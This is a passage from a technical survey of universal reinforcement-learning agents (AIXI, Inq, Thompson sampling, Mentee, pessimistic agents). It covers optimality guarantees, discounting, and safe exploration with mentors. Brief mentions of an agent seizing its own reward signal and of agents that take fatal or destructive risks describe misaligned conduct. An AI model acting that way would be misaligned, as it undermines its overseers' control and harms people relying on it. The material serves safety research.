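Inq must choose an expedition of $m$ steps $m$ times in a row to complete it. This makes the strong form possible, because Inq can abandon an expedition after any step, so a small chance of exploring means only a small loss of value. The value of an agent that committed to long expeditions would drop sharply each time it started one, and this would happen infinitely often.

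The proof relies on a prior with finite entropy. Inq uses weights proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$ for some small ε above 0, which fall slightly faster with complexity than AIXI's. The agent then has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of following any given expedition goes to 0. That probability can go to 0 only if the agent would learn almost nothing more from even the most informative expeditions. The agent can therefore predict the results of any actions over the next $m$ steps, and the policy it considers best is nearly the best.

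The theorem assumes a bounded horizon, as under geometric discounting, so a fixed $m$ is always enough. It also assumes unlimited computation. Cohen and colleagues note that no computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, though Inq can be computable if the class of environments is small enough.

This table compares the agents. The second column refers to the two-armed example, with the settings used above.

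| Agent | When it first tries the better arm | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Never | None of the three forms | – |
| First consistent environment with random bursts | When a burst happens to include it | Weak | Deterministic environments, geometric discounting |
| Optimistic agent | At the first step | Weak | Restricted set of environments |
| Information-seeking agent | Before its horizon ends | Predicts the results of all actions, earns no particular reward | Finite information to gain |
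| BayesExp | In the phase that starts at step 319 | Weak | Horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | After about 45,000 steps on average | In mean | Countable class |
| Inq | Within 18 steps on average | Strong | Bounded horizon, prior with finite entropy |

AIQI, which predicts its own return, also satisfies the strong form, but only to within a fixed tolerance, because it never reduces its rate of random actions.

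### The agents in a maze

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter tested several of these agents in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017). Most of their experiments used a maze of 10 × 10 tiles in which the agent could sense only whether each of the four neighbouring tiles was a wall. The agent received a reward of −1 for stepping onto an empty tile and −10 for bumping into a wall. One tile gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75, but looked like any other. The best strategy was to find this tile and stay there, which earned an average reward of 75 per step.

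The agents planned with ρUCT, the tree search from MC-AIXI-CTW, using 600 samples per decision, a horizon of six steps and a discount of 0.99. Aslanides and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs. Each agent had one of two models. With the simpler model, the agent knew the maze and was uncertain only about which tile gave reward. With the other, it was also uncertain about the walls, the number of reward tiles and how often they gave reward.

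A version of AIXI restricted to these models effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps, whichever model it had. It explored more and collected more reward with the less informed model, because it had more to find out. In a larger maze of 20 × 20 tiles, it settled for a tile with a mediocre reward and did not find a better one, which is a small-scale example of Orseau's effect.

In an example run, the information-seeking agent explored over 90% of its maze within 440 steps and moved past the tile that gives random rewards. The older knowledge-seeking agents, which look for improbable percepts, stayed at that tile when they had the simpler model. Their objective did not include reward, but the random rewards were the only thing left in the maze that they could not predict.

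Thompson sampling did worse than AIXI, although it has a guarantee that AIXI lacks. With the simpler model, it sampled one tile at a time as the reward's possible location, walked there and waited for the rest of its planning horizon. If the tile was more than six steps away, its planner could not find a way to reach the reward, and the agent did nothing useful. AIXI considered all the tiles together and kept moving. The gap narrowed when Aslanides and colleagues instead gave each agent 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of ten steps, because Thompson sampling has to plan in only one environment.

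Cohen and colleagues later tested Inq with the same software and mostly the same settings. In the 10 × 10 mazes, it did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. In 20 × 20 mazes, it did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling.

These experiments are weak tests of the theorems. At a discount of 0.99, the next six steps carry less than 6% of the total weight, whereas Thompson sampling and BayesExp are supposed to follow one policy for long enough to cover nearly all of it. Exploring a maze well also requires little more than visiting new tiles. The results do show that an agent with a stronger guarantee can earn less reward over the few hundred or few thousand steps of an experiment.

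### What a guarantee in the limit leaves open

Suppose an agent always goes left for the first billion steps and then acts as Inq would. Under geometric discounting, this agent is still strongly asymptotically optimal, because the world after step one billion is itself a computable environment and Inq learns to act well in it. The same is true for a delay of any finite length, so the guarantee does not restrict what an agent does in any finite number of steps.

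The difficulty affects every agent, not only those built to be foolish. Suppose a door opens after one particular sequence of 50 left and right moves. The agent gets no reward while trying a code, 0.5 per step while ignoring the door, and 1 per step forever once the door opens. With a discount of 0.99, an agent that knows the code can expect a discounted average reward of at least 0.6 per step, which is more than it gets by ignoring the door, so an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually find the code. There are about $10^{15}$ possible codes, and for any agent, some code takes at least 500 trillion attempts on average to find. A longer discount horizon allows longer codes, and the class of all computable environments contains every one of these doors.

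Under Inq's rule, completing a long expedition can take an extremely long time. The probability of taking the next step of a ten-step expedition is at most 1 in 1,100, so the probability of completing it through those choices alone is below 1 in $10^{30}$. The proof relies on infinitely many attempts to make up for this.

Leike and colleagues give no rate of convergence for Thompson sampling, and they think concrete rates are probably impossible for a class of environments this large. They would prefer guarantees for finite times, which would need further assumptions about the environment. They also see a tension in the definition of asymptotic optimality, because discounting makes the agent care mostly about the near future while the guarantee concerns only the distant future.

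## What does the discount function change?

AIXI's definition doesn't specify a discount function, so a designer has to choose one, as with the prior. The choice determines how far ahead the agent plans, which affects how much it explores and which guarantees it can have.

### How far ahead the agent looks

The simplest choice is a finite lifetime, in which every reward up to step $m$ counts equally and later rewards don't count. The designer has to know $m$ in advance. In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) add that a finite lifetime makes questions about the agent's long-run behaviour meaningless.

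Geometric discounting uses weights $\gamma^k$ and has no end date. One can read $1-\gamma$ as the agent's chance of dying at each step, so $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to an average life of 100 steps. Power discounting uses weights that fall much more slowly, such as $k^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$. The weights $1/(k(k+1))$ are close to the case $\beta = 2$ and easier to calculate with.

The effective horizon is the number of steps after which at most a share ε of the remaining weight is left:

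$$H_t(\varepsilon)=\min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t\le\varepsilon\}$$

Under geometric discounting, the ratio is $\gamma^k$, whatever the agent's age $t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cutoff of one per cent, the ratio first reaches or falls below the cutoff at $k=459$.

The slower weights, $1/(k(k+1))$, equal $1/k-1/(k+1)$, so neighbouring terms cancel in the sum and leave $\Gamma_t=1/t$. The ratio is then $t/(t+k)$, which reaches 0.01 when $k=99t$, so the agent always looks ahead 99 times its current age.

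| Weights | Horizon at step 100 | At step 10,000 | At step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, for a lifetime of 1,000,000 steps | 989,902 | 980,101 | 1 |
| $0.99^k$ | 459 | 459 | 459 |
| $e^{-\sqrt k}/\sqrt k$ | about 110 | about 940 | about 9,200 |
| $1/(k(k+1))$ | 9,900 | 990,000 | 99,000,000 |

### Keeping to a plan

An agent is time consistent if the plan that looks best to it now will still look best later, unless it learns something new. To find out which discounts have this property, Lattimore and Hutter let the weights change with age. Write $d^k_t$ for the weight that an agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. They proved that the agent is time consistent in every environment exactly when, for each $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

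$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\quad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

Multiplying all the weights by $\alpha_k$ changes no decision. The agent may therefore care more or less about the future as a whole, but the relative weight of any two future rewards must stay the same.

AIXI meets this condition whatever discount function its definition uses, because each weight is tied to a fixed time step. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, a reward at step 10 counts 3.8 times as much as one at step 20, whether the agent is at step 1 or step 9. The agent still becomes more patient with age. A reward at step 1 counts three times as much as one at step 2, while a reward at step 1,000 counts only 0.2% more than one at step 1,001.

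Hyperbolic discounting looks similar but measures time from the present, with weights $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$. Economists use it to describe how people choose. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give the example that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have the $100 at once than wait a day for $110. With κ = 0.2 per day, the $110 is initially worth 15.3 and the $100 is worth 14.3, so the $110 is preferred. Thirty days later they are worth 91.7 and 100, and the preference reverses.

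The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only consistent choice if a reward's weight depends only on its delay. With each time step, every reward comes one step closer. The agent's preferences stay consistent only if this rescales all the weights equally, which requires each weight to be the same multiple of the one before it.

### An agent that keeps postponing

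An agent with inconsistent preferences over time can end up with no reward at all. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a single reward at a time of its choosing. The reward is ½ at step 1, ⅔ at step 2, ¾ at step 3 and so on. Suppose the agent always maximizes the total reward from the current step and the next one, ignoring later steps. At step 1 it plans to wait and take ⅔. At step 2 it can get ¾ by waiting one more step, so it waits again, and it never collects anything. A geometric agent with γ = 0.99 collects at step 9 or 10 (the two are tied) and gets about 0.9.

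Programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead, such as MC-AIXI-CTW, discount in this way. Lattimore and Hutter think serious problems are rare in practice, presumably because few games reward endless postponement.

Small inconsistencies do only limited damage. Lattimore and Hutter proved that the agent's loss, measured by its initial weights, is at most the sum of the changes in its weights from one step to the next, plus a remainder for the distant future, so rounding errors are harmless. If a geometric agent with γ = 0.99 plans 459 steps ahead, the bound is about 1% of the weight within its first window. With a window of 12 steps, the longest in the MC-AIXI-CTW experiments, the bound is more than four-fifths of the weight within the first window, so it guarantees very little.

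An agent that knows its preferences will change can account for its later choices when it plans. Suppose the agent can either take a reward of 4 now, or take 1 now and choose at the next step between 3 at once and 1 followed by 3. It currently weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2, so the three sequences are worth 8, 5 and 9. It prefers the last sequence, but at the next step it will weight the two remaining steps by 3 and 1, and so will take the 3 at once. Its best choice now is therefore to take the 4, which is worth 8 rather than 5.

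Lattimore and Hutter proved that there is always a policy of this kind, in which no later self gains by deviating while the others keep to the policy. There may be several. In the postponement example, one such policy collects at odd steps and earns ½, and another collects at even steps and earns ⅔. Lattimore and Hutter count this as another reason to choose a consistent discount from the start.

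*Generalised Discount Functions* (2017) reports a small simulation with agents that already knew their environment. Under geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting, the agents behaved as the theory predicts.

### When a longer view helps

A patient agent has more reason to explore. Suppose going left always gives a reward of 0.5. Going right gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent puts the probability of 1 at one in a thousand. The agent can go back to the left after trying right. Trying right once lowers the expected reward at the current step by about 0.5, and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adding 0.5 at every later step. That is worthwhile only if the discount function gives the current step less than 1/999 of the total weight on the current and later steps.

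With γ = 0.99, the current step always carries 1/100 of the remaining weight, so the agent never tries going right. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, step $t$ carries $1/(t+1)$ of the remaining weight, so trying becomes worthwhile from step 999. The agent waits until about step 2,000 to go right, because the loss from trying weighs less the later it comes.

The same effect explains why an ever-growing horizon makes the Bayes-optimal agent strongly asymptotically optimal in finite ergodic Markov decision processes, where no mistake is permanent. Hutter proved this in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) for any positive prior weights, provided the agent considers only a countable class of such processes.

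The proof compares the agent with a cruder policy $\pi_t$, which at step $t$ ignores everything learned so far, explores the whole environment, and then acts on the results. Leike explains that exploring an environment of this class to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps. If it takes 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, those steps account for more than 99.99% of the remaining discount weight at whatever step they begin. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, they account for half of it if they begin at step 1,000 and 0.1% at step 1,000,000. As this share goes to zero, so does the shortfall of $\pi_t$ in every environment of the class.

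The Bayes-optimal agent has the highest value in the mixture, so its average shortfall cannot exceed that of $\pi_t$:

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,\big[V^*_\nu-V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\nu\big]\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,\big[V^*_\nu-V^{\pi_t}_\nu\big]\;\to\;0$$

No term on the left is negative, and the weight of the true environment does not shrink to zero, so the shortfall in that environment must go to zero.

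### When a longer view hurts

In the class of all computable environments, a long horizon has the opposite effect because some environments require exploration that lasts as long as the horizon. Lattimore and Hutter proved in their 2011 paper on asymptotic optimality that no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in this class with the weights $1/(k(k+1))$.

With these weights, the steps from $t$ to $2t$ carry half of the remaining weight. Suppose left always gives ½ and right always gives ¼. If an agent goes right at every step from $t$ to $2t$, its value is at least 1/16 below the best possible for a quarter of the first $2t$ steps, so its average value over those $2t$ steps is at least 1/64 below the best possible. A weakly optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so after some step $T$ it never goes right for a whole stretch from $t$ to $2t$.

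A second world is identical, except that after $T$, going right for one such stretch unlocks a reward of 1 for every further move to the right. The best policy in this world is always worth at least ⅝. The agent never unlocks the reward and gets at most ½, so it falls short of the best policy by at least ⅛ at every step from $2T$ onward.

Lattimore and Hutter's own agent, which explores in random bursts, avoids this dilemma under geometric discounting. Because the horizon stays fixed, the bursts can eventually become longer than the horizon while still taking up a share of the agent's time that shrinks toward zero.

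Lattimore and Hutter left the discounts in between as an open question, which Lattimore's 2013 thesis answered for deterministic policies. His BayesExp is weakly optimal for every discount whose effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Leike restates the other half of the answer, that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal for any other discount. A deterministic policy can therefore be weakly optimal under geometric discounting and under the weights $e^{-\sqrt k}/\sqrt k$, but not under any power discount.

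Thompson sampling, which uses randomisation, is asymptotically optimal in mean under any of these discounts. Stronger guarantees need a short horizon even with randomisation. Cohen and colleagues' proof for Inq requires a bounded horizon, and Kim and Lee extend their results for AIQI to consistent discounts that fall faster than a geometric one.

Removing the discount does not avoid the problem. Legg and Hutter suggested considering only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so that the agent can add up its rewards without discounting them. Lattimore and Hutter note that all their negative results still hold in that setting, but their positive result does not.

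### No computable horizon is long enough for AIXI

Patience makes a Bayesian agent explore more, but no computable discount, however slow, makes AIXI explore enough. Laurent Orseau showed this in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

Leike's restatement of the proof uses the lengthening corridor that makes AIXI stop exploring. At step 1,000, the corridor must use up all but a thousandth of the remaining weight, which takes 688 steps for γ = 0.99 and 999,000 steps for the weights $1/(k(k+1))$. A program can contain this corridor only if it can calculate the required length, which requires a computable horizon.

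The result is compatible with Hutter's theorem because a growing horizon eventually becomes much longer than the time needed to explore a finite ergodic process, but never much longer than the corridor.

The construction does not apply to incomputable discounts. Hutter once suggested the weights $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $t$. Lattimore and Hutter mention that these weights may have nice theoretical properties. Orseau held that AIXI's behaviour is sometimes suboptimal but still the most rational.

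### Only the next reward

At the other extreme, an agent with a horizon of one step maximises the next reward and ignores all later ones. Leike and Hutter call this agent "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". It predicts computable sequences well. If each correct prediction earns 1 and each wrong one 0, and the prior gives the true environment a weight of $w$, the agent makes fewer than $1/w$ errors over its whole life.

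The agent always takes the action with the highest expected next reward. The true environment has weight $w$ in the mixture, so the correct prediction has an expected reward of at least $w$, and so does the action the agent chooses. If that action is wrong, the hypotheses that predicted a reward for it lose weight, and the weight of the true environment rises to at least $w/(1-w)$. Each error therefore lowers $1/w$ by at least 1. Since $1/w$ can never fall below 1, the agent can make only finitely many errors.

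The argument works for every universal prior, including the dogmatic prior. Under that prior, the punishment for disobedience starts with the next reward, so it can still deter a one-step agent, but only until the agent is nearly certain that the prescribed prediction is wrong. The agent then disobeys, and a single reward for doing so shows that the threatened punishment doesn't follow.

The bound is much weaker than Solomonoff's. For a 10-bit program with a weight of 1/1,024, it allows 1,023 errors, while Solomonoff's allows about 14. The dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 can reduce the true environment's weight by a factor of 200, which raises the bound to about 200,000 errors.

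However, a one-step agent cannot plan. It would choose a reward of 0.01 now over no reward now and a reward of 1 at every later step. In chess, where the only reward comes at the end of the game, it is indifferent between all its moves until one of them can end the game immediately. Designers who run an agent in short episodes for safety accept a milder form of this short-sightedness.

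## Must an agent that is sure to learn take fatal risks?

The agents that learn to act well in every computable environment learn by trying actions, and some actions can be fatal. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step for routine work and has never pressed a certain button. In one world the button is harmless, and the agent earns 1 per step from the first press onward. In another world the button is fatal, and the agent earns 0 per step from the press onward. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart until it presses the button.

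An agent that never presses the button falls short by 0.5 forever in the lucrative world, so it is not even weakly asymptotically optimal. An agent that presses it has no shortfall afterwards in either world, because it gets the maximum in the lucrative one and can do no better in the fatal one. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to press the button eventually, even if it is 99.9% sure that this will kill it.

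Regret does include the reward lost by dying, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do. If the agent presses at step 1,001 out of 10,000, its regret is 4,500 in the fatal world and 500 in the lucrative one. The two figures add up to 5,000 whichever step it chooses, so one of them is always at least 2,500, a quarter of the number of steps. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) concludes that an agent needs prior knowledge to avoid traps. She adds that algorithms whose guarantees don't count mistakes from earlier episodes eventually enter every trap they encounter, if they work in sufficiently general environments.

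### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem that generalises the button example to other events. An event is any set of complete histories, such as all those in which the agent dies. It is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable kind of situation from which a computable plan of fixed length would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability ε. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible, which means that from some time on the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it, even with a small probability.

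They deliberately leave open what counts as destruction. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes, or just that a particular person who saw the history would say the agent was gone. They call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible. They chose the word because an advanced agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself, and would have to lose a great deal of its power to act before it no longer could.

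The theorem needs an assumption about the true environment, which they call No Heaven:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})<1\quad\text{with probability one}$$

In words, the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to the maximum, as it would if nearly full reward went on forever. If this holds and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability one every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The agent's destruction is one such event, so the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the result covers only opportunities that recur with a positive frequency, so it doesn't imply that such an agent will jump off a cliff it passes only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on.

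The proof rests on what Cohen and colleagues call the Try Everything lemma. Suppose an agent keeps passing a switch but only ever flips it seven times. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the eighth flip and then gives a reward of 1 forever. Since the agent never makes an eighth flip, it sees and does the same things in both environments. In the one with the hidden reward, flipping the switch would be worth 1 every time the agent passes it, but by the No Heaven assumption the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin. This shortfall never vanishes, so the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

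The same argument rules out any other finite number of flips, and an induction extends it to plans of any fixed length. A strongly optimal agent attempts such a plan infinitely many times. If each attempt kills the agent with probability at least 0.01, the agent's chance of surviving even 1,000 attempts is below 1 in 20,000.

One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't think it likely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might always be missing out.

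### How far the theorem reaches

The No Heaven assumption rules out less than its name suggests. A world that alternates between rewards of 1 and 0 satisfies it, although the agent receives the maximum reward infinitely often. So does any world whose rewards never exceed 0.9, as long as the agent considers a reward of 1 possible. The assumption fails if the designers decide to give the agent full reward forever, or if the agent takes control of its own reward signal. An agent that recognised such a situation could stop exploring, though Cohen and colleagues remark that this would amount to freezing its policy.

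The assumption makes no difference for the agents that researchers have proposed. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything whether or not there is a heaven within reach. AIQI, which is optimal only to within a fixed tolerance, does so for a simpler reason. It takes random actions at a constant rate, so it eventually carries out every plan of fixed length that it keeps getting the opportunity to try.

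The theorem depends much more on the class of environments in which the agent must perform well. This class includes every computable environment, even those where the eighth flip leads to heaven. The proof doesn't apply if the designer requires good performance only in ergodic environments, where no mistake is permanent, but this assumes that there are no fatal risks. Cohen and colleagues compare this assumption with the common one that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm that relies on the bell curve often does only slightly worse when real noise is different, while one that relies on ergodicity may fail catastrophically because it disregards catastrophes.

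Two things weaken the result in practice. It sets no deadline, so an agent could survive for a billion years and still satisfy it. "Incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases. If engineers fence every cliff and remove all other dangers, the agent counts as incapacitated because its destruction is now inaccessible, although nothing bad has happened to it. The theorem shows that danger and guaranteed learning cannot coexist forever, but it does not establish which ends first.

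### Leaving the risk to the prior

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a Bayesian agent stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives either 0 forever, to which the agent assigns a probability of one half, or 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the reward is always 0 rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent gives up on the action. Given their theorem, they find it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

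This suggests a reply to the whole problem, that it is a mistake to ask for guaranteed learning. A Bayes-optimal agent already weighs the danger against the possible gain. If the two worlds with the button are the only candidates, it presses the button when the probability of the fatal one is below one half and otherwise leaves it alone.

But the probability comes from the prior. The construction behind Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior can put 99% of the weight on any single computable environment. If the prior favours the environment where the button is lucrative, pressing at once is worth at least 0.99 and never pressing is worth at most 0.505, so AIXI will press the button even if it is fatal. If the prior favours the fatal environment, AIXI never presses, even if the button is harmless. In these examples, only pressing the button could correct the weights, and that press may be fatal.

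An agent with an ordinary prior might well make the right choice about the button, but Bayes-optimality gives no assurance of this, because it only requires the agent to act sensibly given its own beliefs. Any assurance has to come from whoever chose the prior, or from someone the agent can ask who knows about the button.

### Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues took the second route with an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. At each step, it either takes the action that looks best under its own mixture or lets a mentor, such as a human, choose. It has one prior over environments and another over policies the mentor might be following, both with finite entropy.

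The rule for deferring resembles Inq's rule for exploring. Let $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ be the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control. The probability of deferring is

$$\theta=\sum_{m\ge 1}c_m\sum_{k<m}\min\left(1,\;\eta V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}/m\right),\qquad c_m=\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$$

where η sets how readily the agent asks. Each weight $c_m$ appears $m$ times in the double sum, and all of them together add up to one, so θ is a proper probability. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching, the more often it hands over control.

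Suppose the effective horizon is bounded and the two priors include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Then the probability of deferring goes to zero, and Mentee's value eventually comes arbitrarily close to the mentor's or exceeds it. Deferring dies out, as Inq's exploration does, because the agent has only a finite amount to learn. Once Mentee has little left to learn from watching the mentor, it can predict how well the mentor's policy would do, and it would switch to that policy if it were better than its current course.

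The comparison starts from the agent's current history, as in asymptotic optimality, so the theorem still holds if Mentee has already fallen into a trap, because the mentor would do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues say they guarantee safe exploration but not overall safety, since Mentee may reach a destructive state through a bad generalisation while acting for itself. In the button example, a Mentee that gave the lucrative world 99% of the weight could press the button without asking the mentor.

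Cohen and colleagues agree that it would be better to have the mentor watch and veto dangerous actions if the mentor could recognise the danger in time, but they doubt that people always can. A person might never stumble into some complicated and deadly sequence of actions, yet still fail to see the danger when an agent begins to carry it out.

Mentee's test mazes had 10 × 10 cells, with about as many traps as reward dispensers. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and a trap gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than its mentor, to which it deferred on only about 7% of steps.

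Beating a mentor who wanders at random is not very hard, and this mentor had exactly the knowledge the problem calls for. Cohen and colleagues also did not compare Mentee with a plain Bayes-optimal agent. The experiment shows that the asymptotically optimal agents do walk into traps, but it doesn't show how much of Mentee's advantage came from its mentor and how much from not exploring.

### An agent that assumes the worst

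Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with the danger that Mentee leaves open, a fatal mistake while the agent acts on its own judgement. Their agent ranks the environments by their current weight and takes them from the top until together they hold more than a share β of the total. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$. The agent then follows the policy whose worst result within the set is best:

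$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent works in the same way but with a maximum in place of the minimum.

Suppose the agent gives the lucrative world a weight of 0.99 and the fatal one 0.01. With β = 0.95, the set contains only the lucrative world, so the agent presses the button. With β = 0.995, the set contains both worlds. Pressing the button then has a worst-case value of 0 and routine work has 0.5, so the agent does not press it. The parameter β determines how improbable a disaster must be before the agent ignores it.

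Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so it too has a mentor. At each step it draws an environment and a possible mentor policy at random, according to their weights, and calculates the policy's value in that environment. It defers to its actual mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of 0. Suppose it draws the lucrative world and a mentor policy that would press the button. That policy's value is 1 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, so with a margin drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent defers one time in four.

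As with Mentee, the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. This holds for every β below 1, so pessimism doesn't keep the agent below the mentor's level in the long run. That is because all the environments in the set come to make nearly the same predictions about what follows from the agent's own behaviour, and those predictions approach the truth, so the worst case becomes hardly worse than what really happens.

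The other theorem is about safety. Let $E$ be any event that has not happened yet, and let $\mu_E$ be an environment identical to the true one until $E$ happens, after which every reward is 0. Then

$$P(\text{the agent itself never causes }E\text{ for the first time})\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Designers don't have to know how to describe $E$. It is enough that the agent's class contains every environment that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory, and that a program could recognise $E$ within similar limits.

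The environment $\mu_E$ is built like the threat in the dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy by punishing any deviation, but here the threat protects people. As long as $E$ has not happened, $\mu_E$ predicts exactly as well as the true environment, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. Bad luck can lower the true environment's weight, but the chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most one in a hundred. If β is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ probably stays in the set. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or defers.

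The drawback is that β must be very close to 1. If $\mu_E$ starts with a weight of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. Events that take a longer program to describe need a β still closer to 1, and nobody can work out the right β for a disaster they can't describe. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act alone for a long time, which would in practice raise the weight of the true environment and with it the weight of $\mu_E$. The protection against $E$ ends if the mentor ever causes it.

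The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough never to start a new kind of disaster will not start a new kind of success either, unless the mentor does so first. The agent can still do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0.5. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, because neither action is new. Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outdo human mentors wherever people overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. Their argument is informal, and they know of contrary evidence from simpler settings, where Gaskett found in 2003 that planning for the very worst case did more harm than good. They have no practical algorithm except for very simple classes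 of environments.

### Delegation with a bound on regret

Mentee and the pessimistic agent have guarantees about the distant future. Kosoy wanted a bound on regret, which includes what the agent loses through traps. She got one by requiring more of the mentor, whom she calls the advisor, and by considering only finitely many hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes a Markov decision process with finitely many states and how the advisor behaves in it.

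The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take a best long-term action with probability greater than ε. It can otherwise be quite bad. If no action is dangerous, an advisor that picks actions at random qualifies.

Her agent works like Thompson sampling, but checks each action before taking it. It draws a hypothesis and adopts the best policy for it, discarding hypotheses whose probability has become too low. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action according to every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action, which is safe because the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

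Suppose the advisor would press the button a tenth of the time in the lucrative world and never in the fatal one, and the agent starts out giving the two worlds equal weight. When the agent would like to press, it delegates to the advisor. This lets it learn about the button without risk, since the advisor would not press in the fatal world. If the advisor presses, the agent knows that the button is safe and can press it too. If the advisor passes up 44 opportunities in a row, the agent's probability for the lucrative world falls below 1%.

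Kosoy proved that the average regret per step, measured against the best possible policy rather than the advisor's, is at most of the order of $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the number of delegations grows roughly as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the agent's horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on the average loss falls to a tenth, and the number of delegations rises only about tenfold. But the bound also grows with the number of hypotheses $N$, at least as fast as $N^{1.5}$, so it cannot cover anything like AIXI's class. The designer also has to set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular discount.

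### Asking for help when no situation repeats

With finitely many states, an agent could eventually ask about each of them. But a real robot or medical program never meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to judge whether a new one is similar enough to one it has already asked about. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) makes this judgement the core of its model. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe then, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. The agent never sees them and learns only by asking the mentor, who shows what to do in the current situation.

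Their main assumption is called local generalisation. If $x$ and $x'$ are two situations and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Using the mentor's answer from $x'$ in situation $x$ changes the chance of survival by at most $L$ times the distance between them.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides a line of possible situations into many short sections, and in each section a separate coin toss decides which of two actions is right. With $L=1$ and 10,000 sections, a wrong action lowers the chance of survival by only 1/40,000 on average. But an agent that has asked about very few of the sections is wrong about half the time,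 so its chance of surviving a million steps is about 4 in a million.

The positive result also depends on the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent takes the action such an algorithm proposes if the mentor took the same action in some nearby situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. The algorithm keeps the number of mistakes low, and the check against nearby situations keeps each mistake small. As the number of steps $T$ grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks.

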